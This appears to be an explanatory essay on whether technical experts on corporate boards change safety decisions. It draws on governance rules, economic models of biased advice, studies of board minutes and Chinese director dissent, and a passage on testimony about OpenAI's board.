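# Do technical experts on corporate boards influence safety decisions?

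## What does a board decide, and what would count as influence by an expert?

A board of directors is the group that legally governs a company. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves the biggest plans, and answers to shareholders for the results. Companies whose products or plants can kill people, such as mines, aircraft makers and hospitals, often give a board seat to someone who understands the danger, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do so too. The hope is that an expert director will make the company safer. That is hard to establish, because a company can have an expert on its board, and even give them formal power, without deciding anything differently. An expert has influence only if the company makes a decision that it would not have made without them.

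### Boards, committees and independence

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large American companies, the board may manage the business itself, but in practice it nearly always directs the people who do. Directors usually meet several times a year, and management, meaning the chief executive and other executives, runs the company in between. The *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, revised 2023) is a non-binding standard from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. It assigns to the board the company's strategy, its budget and largest investments, how much risk it will accept, the pay of top executives, and the choice and, where necessary, replacement of the chief executive. Health and safety appears in a list of laws that the company needs systems to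 obey, alongside tax, competition and data privacy.

Management decides everything else, such as how often someone inspects a pipe, how long a test runs, and whether a night shift works one person short. Accidents often start with small decisions like these. A director can change them only indirectly, through budgets, targets, appointments and questions.

One director also has little power through voting. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones, 2025) reports that most boards of American listed companies have eight to twelve members. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of ten, four votes can therefore pass a motion when six directors attend, and the other directors can always outvote a lone expert. But a company's founding charter can give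 one or more directors extra votes, and its bylaws can require more than a simple majority, so a company could give its safety expert a veto.

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, which are small groups of directors assigned a defined task. Every company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms, has an audit committee, which oversees the accounts, and nearly all have committees for executive pay and for nominating directors. Nearly half of financial firms have a risk committee, Tonello and colleagues report, but in other industries the audit committee usually oversees risk as well. The share of S&P 500 boards with a technology committee rose from 10% in 2018 to 17% in 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

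Board committees' powers vary more than their names suggest. The OECD treats committees as monitoring and advisory bodies, and leaves responsibility for decisions with the full board unless the law provides otherwise. Delaware law, by contrast, lets a board delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, even one with a single director, except the power to change the bylaws or approve matters that need a shareholder vote. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can require a halt to a model release, is towards the powerful end of this range, while a committee that only hears a quarterly safety presentation is at the weak end.

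Boards also differ in how many of their members work for the company. An executive director, typically the chief executive, helps run the business and sits on the board that supervises it. An independent director has no job there and no material business tie to it. Countries test for independence mainly by excluding people who have close ties to the company, its managers, its auditor or its large shareholders, or who receive income from the company beyond the director's fee. The purpose is to stop managers from supervising themselves. The drawback for safety is that the people who know a hazardous plant best are often the ones who run it, so the tests exclude them. An outsider with comparable knowledge may well have worked for a competitor or a supplier.

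### Who counts as an expert

An expert director has professional knowledge of the technology, the hazard or the control system that the board oversees. An engineer who designed reactors knows the technology. Someone who has spent a career working on explosions or infections knows the hazard, including how the harm comes about, how far it spreads and what tends to set it off. Knowledge of the control system, or safety management, covers how a large organisation inspects its equipment, gets bad news to the top and gives a shift supervisor the authority to stop work. One person may have all three kinds of knowledge, but a machine-learning researcher may know only the technology. That may be the least useful kind for a director, because a board supervises the control system far more than the technology.

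Companies' own disclosures rarely make these distinctions. In 2025 they credited 44% of S&P 500 directors with technology expertise, up from 20% in 2021, and 27% with cybersecurity experience. Tonello and colleagues warn that companies report these skills themselves, and that the lists reflect corporate priorities as much as verified ability. Some investors have told the accounting firm EY that the label "technology" may no longer be specific enough. *Questions for Boards on Emerging Technologies* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that in 2026 companies credited only 5% of S&P 500 directors with AI experience, a narrower category, though 37% of the companies listed at least one such director.

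Having an expert on the board does not by itself determine much about what the board decides. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), a review of 3,048 American companies by ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found 481 that disclosed a director with AI skills and 275 that disclosed a policy on AI. Even if all 275 were among the 481, 206 companies would have disclosed such a director but no policy.

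### Five routes of influence

A director influences a decision if its content or timing would have been different without them. This can happen in at least five ways.

1. Blocking a decision: a mining company's directors vote down a plan to reopen a shaft before engineers have repaired its ventilation.
2. Asking for information before approving: a director will not vote on a new aircraft part until the board has seen the raw test results, and the launch slips by a month.
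3. Setting the agenda: a physician on a hospital's board gets infection rates discussed at every meeting.
4. Choosing or removing the chief executive: a board passes over the candidate with the best sales record for one who ran a refinery safely.
5. Causing management to change a plan before the board sees it: managers add a second relief valve to a proposal because they know that the engineer on the board will ask about it.

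Votes, requests, agenda items and dismissals all leave some trace. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, counted such traces in the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and included what each person said. Boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues. They took an initiative of their own on 8.1%, ranging from revising the details of a lease to writing a new policy in place of management's. They were given a single option on 99% of issues and voted against the chief executive, wholly or in part, on only about 3%. Directors did at least one of these three things in 63% of meetings, so votes alone would understate how active the boards were. The counts cover all directors, so they show how common each kind of action is but not what experts in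 particular did.

Such a count would miss the relief valve in the last example, because the managers changed the plan in their own offices and the board saw and approved only the improved version. This may be an important part of what boards do. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, a survey of the research by Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), reports the view of Myles Mace, who studied American boards firsthand around 1970. He thought that the discipline boards provide came largely from executives knowing they would periodically have to appear before the directors.

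*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) sets out a model, used by political scientists to study presidents and legislatures, in which one side makes a proposal and the other accepts or vetoes it. A veto leaves things as they were, and each side wants the result as close as possible to its own ideal. Suppose a factory makes 100 tonnes a day, management wants 150, and the board, which follows its expert, thinks 110 would be best. The board will accept anything from 100 to 120, because 120 is no further from 110 than 100 is. (In general, if *q* is the present level and *p* is the board's ideal, and *p* is larger, the board will accept anything from *q* to 2*p* − *q*.) Managers who know this propose 120, and the board approves it unanimously. Without the veto, the plant would have gone to 150, so the expert has cut the increase from 50 tonnes to 20, even though no one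 voted against the proposal.

In this model nobody ever uses the veto, so the number of vetoes doesn't measure how much power the veto gives. Vetoes occur only when the proposer is unsure what the other side will accept, which means a recorded veto may be partly a sign that management misjudged its board. This argument assumes that the board would follow its expert. If the other directors would approve 150 tonnes over the expert's objection, management has no reason to offer 120, and the minutes may again show hardly any vetoes, so a record with few vetoes is equally consistent with a weak board and with one that management heeds.

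An expert may influence management's proposals before they reach the board. In principle, one way to detect this influence is to check whether the proposals change when an expert joins or leaves the board. Weingast and Moran (1982) used a similar test in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a study of the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition. They argued that the rarity of congressional hearings did not prove the agency had escaped control, as its critics claimed. Rare hearings were just as compatible with tight control, because the more effective the threat of punishment is, the less often Congress has to act on it. They found that the mix of cases the agency brought between 1964 and 1976 changed with the political leanings of the senators who oversaw it. The test is imperfect for a company because a recent accident may have prompted both the expert's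 appointment and the new proposals.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing accident rates at companies with and without experts can make experts look harmful even when they help, because companies do not appoint experts at random. Suppose 60 of 100 hazardous firms appoint an expert, but only 10 of 100 safer firms do. Suppose also that an expert cuts the chance of an accident by a quarter, from 20% to 15% at a hazardous firm and from 5% to 3.75% at a safer one. The expected accident rate would still be higher at firms with an expert (about 13%) than at firms without one (about 10%), because most of the firms with an expert are hazardous.

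| | With an expert | Without an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous firms | 60 firms at 15%: 9 accidents | 40 firms at 20%: 8 accidents |
| Safer firms | 10 firms at 3.75%: 0.375 accidents | 90 firms at 5%: 4.5 accidents |
| All firms | 9.375 accidents in 70 firms: 13.4% | 12.5 accidents in 130 firms: 9.6% |

Experts prevent accidents everywhere in this example, but firms with an expert still have more accidents because six in seven of them are hazardous, compared with fewer than one in three firms without one. This misleading correlation is called a selection effect, and it arises because companies that appoint experts already differ from those that do not.

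Adams and colleagues regard this as a central difficulty in the study of boards, since companies choose their boards in response to the problems they face. They give the example of two firms, one with a larger board and worse results. Each may already have the board size that suits its circumstances, in which case the weaker firm would do even worse with a smaller board, although comparing the two firms suggests that it should shrink its board.

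The bias can also make experts look more effective than they are. A company whose managers already care about safety may be more willing to appoint a specialist, and its good record is then partly due to the managers. Where researchers can measure the hazard, they can compare companies that face similar hazards, as the rows of the table do, but they seldom know everything the company knew when it made the appointment. ISS found that 83% of the companies with an AI-skilled director were in five sectors, so a raw comparison of companies with and without one would largely compare industries.

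### Better evidence

A rule that forces companies to appoint experts comes closest to solving this problem, because companies no longer choose whether to have one. If a law made the 130 firms in the table that lack an expert appoint one, their expected accidents would fall from 12.5 to about 9.4, while the 70 firms that already had one would see no change. Comparing the changes in the two groups would give the true effect, a reduction of a quarter. But real rules often arrive with other reforms, and a company forced to appoint an expert may pick a compliant one or ignore the one it appoints.

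Such a study can show whether accidents fell, but not what the expert did. The best single source for that is usually an accident inquiry that can demand documents and question witnesses, because it can compare the minutes with internal emails and the engineers' own warnings. Minutes alone are the next best source. People write them at the time, without knowing how things will turn out, and detailed minutes record small interventions that nobody would remember later. They can also correct the public record. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that boards had clearly forced out at least two of the four chief executives who left the Israeli companies, which no public source would have shown. But few companies let researchers read their minutes, and minutes omit whatever directors and executives say to each other outside meetings.

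Sworn testimony can reveal those conversations. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, former director Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her in private that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Testimony is stronger evidence than an interview because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Still, witnesses speak years after the event, often have a stake in the outcome, and answer the questions that lawyers choose to ask.

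Ordinary interviews and surveys rank lower as evidence. In one set of surveys that Adams and colleagues describe, 80% of directors, few of them American, agreed that they were involved in setting strategy, but minutes from Israeli board meetings show that boards almost never had two options to choose between. The surveys and minutes cover different companies, so they don't directly contradict each other, but directors have reason to remember their own role as larger than it was. Raw correlations and companies' skills lists rank lowest.

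Accident inquiries are detailed, but they are biased because they only follow disasters. The cases they collect are therefore ones in which any expert on the board failed, was absent or went unheard. If an expert's question led managers to fit a second valve and nothing exploded, there would be no inquiry to record it.

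## Why do boards depend on management for information, and how much can expertise help?

A director can ask for a second relief valve only if they know that the first is unreliable, and they usually have to learn that from management. Suppose a refinery has several thousand places where a pipe could corrode. Site managers choose which places to inspect and how often. Inspectors measure the thickness of the metal, an engineer turns the readings into a list of overdue repairs, a division head turns the list into a percentage, and the chief executive's staff put the percentage on a slide. The board can miss the one dangerous pipe even if nobody lies, because each person leaves out what looks unimportant and has some reason to make their own unit look well run. Several industrial disasters involved warnings that never reached the top, as did events at OpenAI.

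Directors are badly placed to notice what management leaves out. Adams and Ferreira (2005) point out in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that many directors have full-time jobs at other companies and rely on the chief executive to tell them what they need to know. A board might try to punish a chief executive who withholds information, but directors spend so little time in the company that they may not know what to ask for.

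Management knows more about the company than the board does, a gap economists call information asymmetry. An expert on the board should be able to narrow this gap, and a well-known model of advice gives a rough idea of how much that helps.

### A model of biased advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something a decision-maker does not and wants a somewhat different decision. The adviser can send any message without penalty but offers no proof, and the decision-maker then acts.

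To apply this to a board, suppose the risk at a plant is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only management knows the value. The board chooses a level of precaution and wants it to match the risk. Management wants a level lower by an amount *b*, because the precautions come out of its budget and cause delays. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level it wanted, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

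If *b* = 0.1 and the board believed precise reports, management at a plant with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. Once the board learned to add 0.1 to each report, management would report 0.4, and so on. The board therefore cannot believe any precise report, even though the two sides want nearly the same thing.

A vague report can be credible. Sobel and Crawford proved that the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. With *b* = 0.1 there are two intervals, and management says that the risk is either below 0.7 or above 0.7. The board then sets precautions at the middle of that interval, 0.35 or 0.85. If the risk is exactly 0.7, management wants a precaution level of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so either message suits it equally. If the risk is 0.8, management wants a level of 0.7. It tells the truth because claiming that the risk is below 0.7 would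 lower precautions to 0.35, which is too low even for management.

The number of intervals is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. That allows seven when *b* is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. Once *b* reaches 0.25 there is only one, and management's report carries no information at all. The board's average loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

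The first term is what the board would lose from vagueness if all the intervals were equally wide. The second is the extra loss because they are not: the message that management is tempted to overuse has to cover a wider range. For *b* = 0.1 the sum is 0.021 + 0.010, or 0.031. A board that heard nothing would always choose 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average, so even a biased and vague report removes more than 60% of the loss. (This assumes that the two sides settle on the most informative pattern available. There is always another in which the board ignores management and management says nothing useful.)

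### What an expert adds

Suppose the board has an expert who can tell, without management's help, whether the risk is in the lower or upper half of the range, and management knows which half the expert has identified. The same reasoning applies within that half, but *b* is now larger relative to the remaining range. For a range of width *w*, the number of intervals is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than *w*, and the first term of the loss becomes *w*²/(12*N*²).

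With *w* = 0.5 there are still two intervals, but they are very unequal. If the expert has found that the risk is in the upper half, management can credibly report only whether it is above or below 0.95. The board's loss falls to 0.015. If the expert can identify the correct quarter of the range, *w* is 0.25 and only one interval remains. Management's report then adds no information, but the loss falls further, to 0.005.

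| What the expert can identify | Average loss without management's report | Average loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.031 |
| The correct half | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| The correct quarter | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In this example, the expert makes management's report less useful but leaves the board better informed overall. The last column falls because the expert's knowledge more than makes up for what management stops revealing. A board that judged its expert by how frank managers had become would wrongly conclude that the expert had not helped.

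This example may make expertise look more helpful than it is, however, because the expert is never wrong. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) found that when a decision-maker has information that is only roughly right, both sides can end up worse off. In the paper's example, the truth is 0, a half or 1, and the adviser wants a decision that is a third higher than the truth. If the decision-maker knows nothing, the adviser reports a 0 honestly, because exaggerating would push the decision up to 0.75, further than the adviser wants. The average loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

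She then gives the decision-maker a private signal that is right 70% of the time. An adviser who sees a 0 can now exaggerate with less risk, because the decision-maker's own signal will probably bring the decision back down. The adviser therefore no longer reports honestly, which leaves the decision-maker with only the signal and an average loss of 6/85, or about 0.071. The decision-maker would have done better to promise never to look at the signal, but no one would believe that promise, because looking always helps once the adviser has spoken.

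Moreno de Barreda also shows that for any given bias, a precise enough signal ends communication. Whether the decision-maker gains or loses overall depends on the kind of knowledge they have. She describes earlier work by Lai (2014) in which the decision-maker knows only whether the truth is above or below some cutoff, much like the expert who can identify the correct half. There too the adviser says less, but the decision-maker is always better off. Chen (2012), in *Value of public information in sender–receiver games*, found that more accurate public information, which both sides can see, does not always help the person being advised, again because the adviser may reveal less. For a board, the worrying case is a director who knows enough to second-guess management but not enough to do without its advice, such as a software engineer on the board of a chemical company.

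### Evidence that management can show, and facts that nobody has gathered

In real companies, management can often support its reports to the board with evidence, such as an inspection certificate or raw test data. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Sobel and Crawford approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which advisers can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it.

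Suppose a board knows that every plant has a safety score and that managers can prove theirs. The manager with the best score will show it. The board then assumes that any manager who stays silent has a worse score, so the second-best manager shows theirs too, and so on until almost everyone has disclosed. The argument fails if directors don't know the score exists, because they won't notice that it is missing. An expert who has run similar plants knows which tests a competent operator performs, and can treat a missing result as bad news. This may be worth more to a board than the ability to estimate the risk independently, and it takes much less work.

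Outside knowledge can also backfire. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, combined a model with a laboratory experiment in which one person could disclose or withhold a fact and another had to guess it, sometimes with the help of a public signal. When the signal looked favourable, people disclosed less and relied on it instead, and the guessers could know less than they would have without it. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable, enough to change people's beliefs but too noisy to replace the missing fact. A good safety rating from an outside body could similarly leave a board knowing less if it leads managers to disclose less.

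Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that better outside information can leave the listener worse off when disclosure itself hurts the adviser, but not when concealment or falsification does. That is an argument for penalizing concealment, for instance by dismissing managers who hide a failed test, and for making disclosure easy by routinely sending test results to the board.

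Management often doesn't know the facts, though all these models assume that the adviser does. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) extends the Sobel and Crawford model to advisers who must first pay to learn the facts, like a banker who has little idea what a company is worth until a research team studies it. If no one has measured the pipe, even a frank manager has nothing to report, and a manager who expects bad news may prefer not to measure it. An expert can then help by getting the board to order and pay for the measurement.

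Squared losses are another simplification that matters for safety, because they make too much precaution exactly as bad as too little. At a plant that could explode, too little is far worse, so a sensible board would choose a level of precaution well above the middle of the interval it was given.

### Why managers may tell a strict board less

In the examples so far, management shares information because doing so has no downside. Adams and Ferreira (2007) add one. Their board both advises the chief executive and monitors them, which in the model means trying to take over the decision. The chief executive knows which set of projects the company should consider. The directors have the expertise to judge those projects, but only if someone tells them which ones they are, much as a metallurgist can assess a pipe only after learning which pipe is in doubt.

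Sharing information with the board brings the chief executive better advice. It also makes the board more likely to intervene, since directors who understand the options have more to gain by choosing for themselves. An independent board intervenes more because it finds it easier to oppose the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira find that the chief executive tells the board everything if its independence is below a cutoff and nothing if it is above. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board than with the strictest one they could elect.

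If the chief executive's preferred project differs from the shareholders' by 0.1, the model's formulas imply that disclosure raises the chance of a takeover by a fully independent board from 1% to about 4%. The chief executive would benefit from staying silent only if he or she valued control at more than about twenty times the average loss from an uninformed decision. That multiple depends on how hard the model makes it for directors to intervene, so it is not an estimate of real behaviour. But it suggests that the problem is most serious with chief executives who strongly value control, or with boards that intervene readily.

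One solution is to give the jobs of advising and overruling the chief executive to separate boards. Several European countries have a management board and a separate supervisory board. In the model, a chief executive always confides in a board that can only advise, as long as it does not pass the information to the board that can overrule them. Similarly, a safety expert would probably hear more as a consultant to management but could do more about what they heard as a director with a veto.

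The trade-off arises only because the chief executive controls the board's information. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence will not improve governance unless boards also get better access to information. An expert who can visit the plant, question engineers privately and receive inspection reports directly depends much less on the chief executive's goodwill.

### Who should make the decision

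If management knows more and wants nearly the same thing, the board might do better to let it decide. In the refinery example with *b* = 0.1, management left to itself would set precautions 0.1 too low every time, for a loss of 0.1², or 0.010. The board loses 0.031 if it listens to management and then decides for itself, and 0.015 if it decides with an expert who can identify the correct half of the range. The board does better by deciding for itself only when the expert can narrow the risk to about a third of the range. By this measure, a moderately good expert who persuades the board to overrule management increases the board's loss.

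Harris and Raviv (2008) built a fuller model of this choice in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*. In their model, the best decision depends on two facts, one that insiders know and one that outside directors can learn with effort. Insiders want to run the company on a larger scale than is best for shareholders. Whichever group controls the board can make the decision or hand it to the other group, and neither tells the other everything it knows.

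Outsiders should generally control the board when their knowledge and the insiders' knowledge matter about equally, or when the insiders' bias is large compared with what they know. Insider control is better for shareholders when the insiders' knowledge matters much more. Harris and Raviv suggest that this may be true of young high-technology companies, and predict that such companies will have few outside directors and leave insiders in charge. Developers of advanced AI seem to fit this description.

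In the model, outside directors who have learned something delegate decisions to insiders less often than they should, given how much the insiders still know. Shareholders would sometimes be better off if these directors had remained ignorant and delegated. Adding more outsiders doesn't solve the problem, because each one makes it more likely that somebody will study the question but also tempts the others to leave the studying to someone else.

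These conclusions have a serious limitation for safety decisions, because Harris and Raviv's model assumes that outside directors want only to maximise profit and counts no harm to workers or neighbours. Managers' bias may be modest relative to what shareholders want but much larger relative to what people living next to the plant want. In the refinery example, once the bias *b* exceeds 0.29, a board does better deciding in complete ignorance than letting management choose. The case for delegation therefore weakens as more of the harm falls on outsiders, provided that directors care about them.

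A board can also let management decide within a limit. Harris and Raviv note that this is the best choice for uninformed outsiders. In the refinery example, requiring a minimum precaution level of 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.010 to 0.0087. An expert who can tell which half of the range the risk is in can lower the loss to 0.0073 by setting the minimum at 0.1 for the lower half and 0.6 for the upper half. So this expert, whose knowledge was too rough to justify taking the decision away from management, can still improve it by setting the minimum.

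### What happened when a rule forced companies to add outsiders

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested the central idea of these models, that outside directors help only where they can easily inform themselves. They used a change in American rules between 1999 and 2003, when the stock exchanges and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate governance, began to require boards with a majority of independent directors and audit committees with only independent directors. Some companies already complied, and the others had to add outsiders. Tung (2011) explains in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* that the researchers compared how the performance of the two groups changed between 2000 and 2005.

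They treated a company as hard for outsiders to understand when few stock analysts followed it, when the analysts' earnings forecasts disagreed, and when those forecasts turned out to be wrong.

On average, adding independent directors had no statistically significant effect, but this average combined two opposite results. The table shows the changes associated with a 10% increase in the share of independent directors, for the quarter of companies where information was easiest to obtain and the quarter where it was hardest. Tobin's Q is the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them.

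| | Cheapest information | Most expensive information |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

Because a rule forced the change, this is much better evidence than a simple comparison of companies, and the results are in the direction the models predict. The size of the effects is harder to accept. On a board of ten, a tenth of the seats is one director, and it would be surprising if one extra outsider cut a company's market value by close to 16%. The period also included the collapse of technology shares, which may have especially hurt companies that were hard to forecast.

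Tung also objects that directors can see far more than analysts can, so a company that analysts find hard to understand may be clear to its board. He adds that companies partly control how well outsiders understand them, through the guidance they give to analysts. He cites a study of Indian companies that improved the quality of their accounts when foreign banks arrived, apparently to borrow on better terms. If companies can become more transparent when they have a reason to, a board might be able to make hard-to-get information easier to obtain.

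Duchin and colleagues checked whether their results reflected directors' expertise, which they measured by financial expertise, academic posts, and work as an executive or consultant elsewhere. Expertise had no statistically significant effect on performance. But none of these categories covers knowledge of a physical hazard, and the study measured profits and share prices, which may not change for years after a company starts to neglect maintenance.

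Two other studies bear on Adams and Ferreira's claim that strict monitoring comes at the expense of advice. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied boards on which most of the independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards monitored better by several measures. For example, they tied the chief executive's job more closely to performance, and their companies manipulated earnings less. But the companies also made worse acquisitions and had lower market values, and they lost more value where operations were complex. That fits the theory, although a selection effect could explain part of it. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015), in *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity*, found that the share of board activity taking place in committees rose from 36% to 47% after Sarbanes-Oxley, so more of the work now happens without insiders in the room. The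 change does not appear to have made companies more valuable.

There is also evidence against the case for friendly boards. Tung describes a 2009 study of Fortune 100 companies in which Hwang and Kim looked for independent directors who shared a background with the chief executive, such as the same university, military service or home region. Chief executives with such boards earned more, and the more extra pay Hwang and Kim attributed to these ties, the worse the company performed afterwards. These companies should have performed well if friendliness led to franker disclosure and better advice.

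## What happens in the boardroom when one director is the specialist?

Models of boards mostly treat the directors as a single decision-maker. A specialist director, appointed mainly for one field such as cybersecurity or climate, is one person among perhaps ten and usually has to persuade colleagues who know less about the subject. Very few researchers have been able to watch this happen. The nearest substitutes are the Israeli minutes, public records of how Chinese directors vote, and what directors tell interviewers.

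### Opposition behind closed doors

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach divided 4,758 pages of minutes from Israeli board meetings into 2,459 items. Boards seldom opposed the chief executive, and directors split on only 3.3% of votes. They argued more often, but many directors who lost the argument voted with the majority anyway.

Two of the boards thought management's proposed budget was much too large. One told the chief executive to come back with a smaller one. At the other company, the chief executive said he saw the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his budget. Both boards had spotted the problem, so the second needed directors who were willing to risk a fight, and more expertise would not obviously have helped.

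Expertise might have mattered more in another pair of cases, in which management wanted to retire many employees early. At the first company, a director asked about costs, the chief executive gave a total without a breakdown, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The second board received a detailed breakdown but still postponed its decision to the next meeting, because it wanted to know which employees would qualify and which professions the company would hire to replace them. Someone who has run a similar operation is more likely to notice that a single total is an inadequate answer. The share of items on which boards asked for more information ranged from 1% to 21% across companies.

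The boards were least assertive on business matters, where they rejected or changed only 1% of proposals, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards. If decisions about a hazardous technology reach the board as part of a business project, directors may rarely challenge them.

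The sample is small and unusual. The state wholly owned nine of the eleven companies, government ministers chose the directors, and directors earned $185 to $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors to be more active. But earlier interviews at large listed companies, most of them American, also showed that directors avoid confronting the chief executive, so the low rate of opposition is probably not unique to Israel. The study does not compare technical specialists with other directors.

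### When dissent is public

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains. *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers 878,193 proposals from 3,728 companies between 2004 and 2019. At least one director dissented on 2,394 of them, or 0.27%. Israeli directors split in private about twelve times as often. The countries differ in many ways, but directors who know investors will read about a dispute have an extra reason to settle it before the vote.

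*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) examines 859 disputed proposals from 2004 to 2012 to find out which directors dissent. Its main test compares directors who voted differently on the same proposal. This removes much of the selection effect that affects other research on boards, because the directors being compared share the same company, board and proposal.

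Lawyers dissented most, with odds almost twice those of a mixed group of other professions. If someone in that group had a one in three chance of dissenting, a comparable lawyer would have a chance of nearly one in two. Chief executives and chairs of other companies dissented least, perhaps because they sympathised with management. Jiang and colleagues put engineers in the mixed group with consultants and retirees, so the study cannot show whether technical experts dissent more than others.

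The evidence shows that directors dissent less when they depend on management. Directors in their first term, who still needed reappointment, dissented less than colleagues in their second and last. Directors who shared a home province, university or former employer with the company's leaders also dissented less. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Khanna and Ma, 2013) found that directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left, or in the 60 days before a chair's departure. Even then, dissenters usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised management openly. *Courtesy calls for reciprocity* found that Chinese directors who joined boards before they had the required qualification dissented less than others, apparently out of gratitude to the insiders who had chosen them.

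Although 92% of the disputed proposals passed, dissent changed how outsiders treated the companies. Share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% around the announcement, banks lent the companies less in the following years, and regulators became more likely to punish them. Jiang and colleagues call this passive monitoring, because the dissenter informs outsiders without changing the decision. A safety specialist's objection can't have this effect if it stays in confidential minutes.

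Dissent had mixed consequences for the directors themselves. About 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of colleagues who had not dissented, and fewer were reappointed (44.6% against 55.6%). But over the next three years they gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than those colleagues. When a regulator punished the company, dissent cut a director's chance of a penalty from about 44% to 31%. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation* found instead that vigilant Chinese directors lost more directorships and gained no reward in the long run, possibly because companies prefer lax monitors. The two studies measure vigilance differently, and the gain that Jiang and colleagues found is small, so a specialist would be unwise to count on it.

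Outside pressure can make directors more willing to oppose management. Ding and colleagues studied directors who had sat on a board with someone the regulator later fined or banned for negligence. These directors became about twice as likely to vote against management, and the change lasted for years. *Governance by One-Lot Shares*, by Cao, Xuan and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a quasi-official investor bought a tiny stake in some companies. Independent directors at those companies dissented more, and insiders diverted less of the companies' money. None of these directors had become more expert, which suggests that many had kept quiet about doubts they already had.

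Penalties can also drive directors away. Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021) reports that independent directors at at least 20 companies resigned after the ruling, in a fraud case at Kangmei Pharmaceutical. China has since changed the rules. According to Glass Lewis' *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms*, independent directors must spend more days on site, and those who did their basic duties may escape punishment for problems they missed. The voting studies mostly describe the system before these changes.

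Chinese figures are a poor guide to how often directors disagree elsewhere. Khanna and Ma think they are a lower bound, because boards work harder to resolve a dispute that the law would make public. The state or another large shareholder controls many of the companies, and independent directors usually hold only about a third of the seats. About three-quarters of the disputed proposals concerned investments and restructuring, deals with related companies, accounting or appointments, on which an engineer would not be the best judge. Directors' reasons for keeping quiet probably apply outside China too, since directors in most countries depend on someone else for their seats and want to keep them.

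### How many specialists are there?

In *Specialist Directors*, Shapira and Nili (2024) counted specialists on the boards of large American companies. They read every S&P 500 company's proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, for 2016, 2019 and 2022. They also read the proxy statements of 100 smaller companies and interviewed six people with experience of choosing directors. The number of S&P 500 directors credited with each kind of expertise rose steeply.

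| Expertise claimed | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 25 | 200 | 723 |
| Safety | 9 | 39 | 189 |
| Diversity | 15 | 25 | 150 |
| Environmental, social and governance issues in general | 51 | 265 | 1,049 |

Boards replace their members slowly, so Shapira and Nili asked how just 149 companies had come to have 723 directors labelled as cybersecurity experts, nearly five per board. Of these directors, 570 had gained the label since 2019, but only 199 of them had joined the board in that time. Another 348 gained it when their company added a cybersecurity row to its skills matrix, a table of which director has which skill. The other 23 ticked a box that they had previously left blank.

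The short biographies in the same documents suggested real expertise in cybersecurity for only 275 of the 723 directors. The others may know something about it, as many former chief executives do, but it was probably not central to their careers. Some had taken a course, including three directors of TE Connectivity, an electronics manufacturer, who earned a certificate in cybersecurity oversight. One interviewee complained that "everybody's checking every box". Shapira and Nili did not check the biographies of the 189 safety experts in this way, so that figure may be inflated too.

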